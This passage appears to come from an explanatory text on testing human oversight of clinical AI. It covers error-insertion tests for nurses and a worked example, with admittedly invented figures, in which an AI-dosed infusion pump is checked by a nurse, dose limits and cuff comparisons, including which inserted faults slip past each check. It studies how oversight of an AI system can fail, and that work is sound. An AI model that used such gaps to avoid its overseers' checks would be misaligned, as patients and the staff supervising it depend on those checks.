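Small tests give imprecise results. If nurses catch 48 of 60 inserted errors, the detection rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 88%. Measuring the rate of wrongful overrides requires many more cases, because nurses would wrongly override only about 3 of 1,000 correct recommendations at a rate of 0.3%, and about 10 at a rate of 1%. The hospital can collect these cases from ordinary work if someone later checks which recommendations were correct.

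Errors should be rare during the test, because nurses will be more suspicious than usual if every third recommendation is wrong. The hospital should also set the pass mark before it sees the results, or it may be tempted to accept whatever score the nurses achieve.

Comparing how often clinicians catch inserted errors and naturally occurring ones can show whether the test is realistic. In the Kenyan clinics described earlier, 48 of 115 harmful recommendations did not appear in the final notes, so clinicians kept out at most 42%. If clinicians in the same clinics had caught 90% of inserted errors, those errors would probably have been too easy to spot.

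*Evolution of deep learning* also recommends comparing clinicians' decisions, review times and serious errors with and without AI. The error test cannot show whether nurses do worse with the program than without it.

The hospital should repeat the test after software updates, changes in staffing and long periods without errors, when nurses may check less carefully.

### Assessing an infusion pump

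Suppose a hospital wants to use AI dosing for the blood pressure pump. The program adjusts the rate every minute by itself, and one nurse supervises two patients. The pump has the limits described above, a maximum rate of 20 mL/h and an increase of at most 1 mL/h every 10 minutes. Every 15 minutes, it compares the arterial reading with a cuff reading. If they differ by more than 15 mmHg, it returns to the last dose that a nurse confirmed and calls the nurse.

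The hospital inserts 100 errors over several months. A safeguard counts as catching an error if it keeps the excess dose harmlessly small until someone corrects the error. All the figures are invented, but the result for the cuff follows from the 93% calculated earlier.

| Inserted error | Number | Nurse catches | Safeguards catch from the rest | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose that hides a change in the patient, such as bleeding | 40 | 34 | 0 | 6 |
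| Sudden increase to a very high dose | 25 | 5 | 19 (dose limits) | 1 |
| Arterial sensor that reads 20 mmHg too low | 20 | 0 | 19 (cuff comparison) | 1 |
| Dose slightly too high, with accurate readings | 15 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 38 | 22 |

The nurse does best when she has information the program lacks. Even if a bleeding patient's blood pressure looks normal, the nurse can see that the patient is pale and that the dose has been climbing for an hour.

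The overseer is much less useful against a sudden overdose, because she is often with her other patient when it starts. The dose limits slow the increase until she arrives. The limits fail once, because staff removed them during an earlier emergency and forgot to restore them.

The nurse catches none of the arterial sensor errors, because her screen shows the same false pressure that the program uses. Two cuff comparisons usually reveal the fault within 30 minutes. In that time, the limit on increases lets the program raise the dose only from 8 to 11 mL/h. Without the limit, the dose could reach 20 mL/h before the first comparison, and the cuff would reveal the fault too late. The comparisons also give the nurse about 12 false alarms a day from her two patients.

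The nurse and the dose limits both miss most slight overdoses because the readings are accurate and the dose is within the permitted range. The extra drug still narrows blood vessels and can reduce blood flow to the bowel or fingers. Monitoring many pumps might show that doses have risen since the last update, which could protect later patients but would come too late for some of the first.

The test does not include a motor that runs too fast. An independent flow meter and clamp could stop the overdose, but the patient would then be without the drug, so the nurse would need a second pump ready at the bedside.

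Suppose the hospital repeats the test six months later, and nurses now catch only 26 of the 40 errors that hide a change in the patient. The total number of missed errors rises from 22 to 30, even though the program, the pump and its limits are the same. The hospital would then have to get the nurses to check more closely again, or find another way to detect those changes, before it could rely on the original result.
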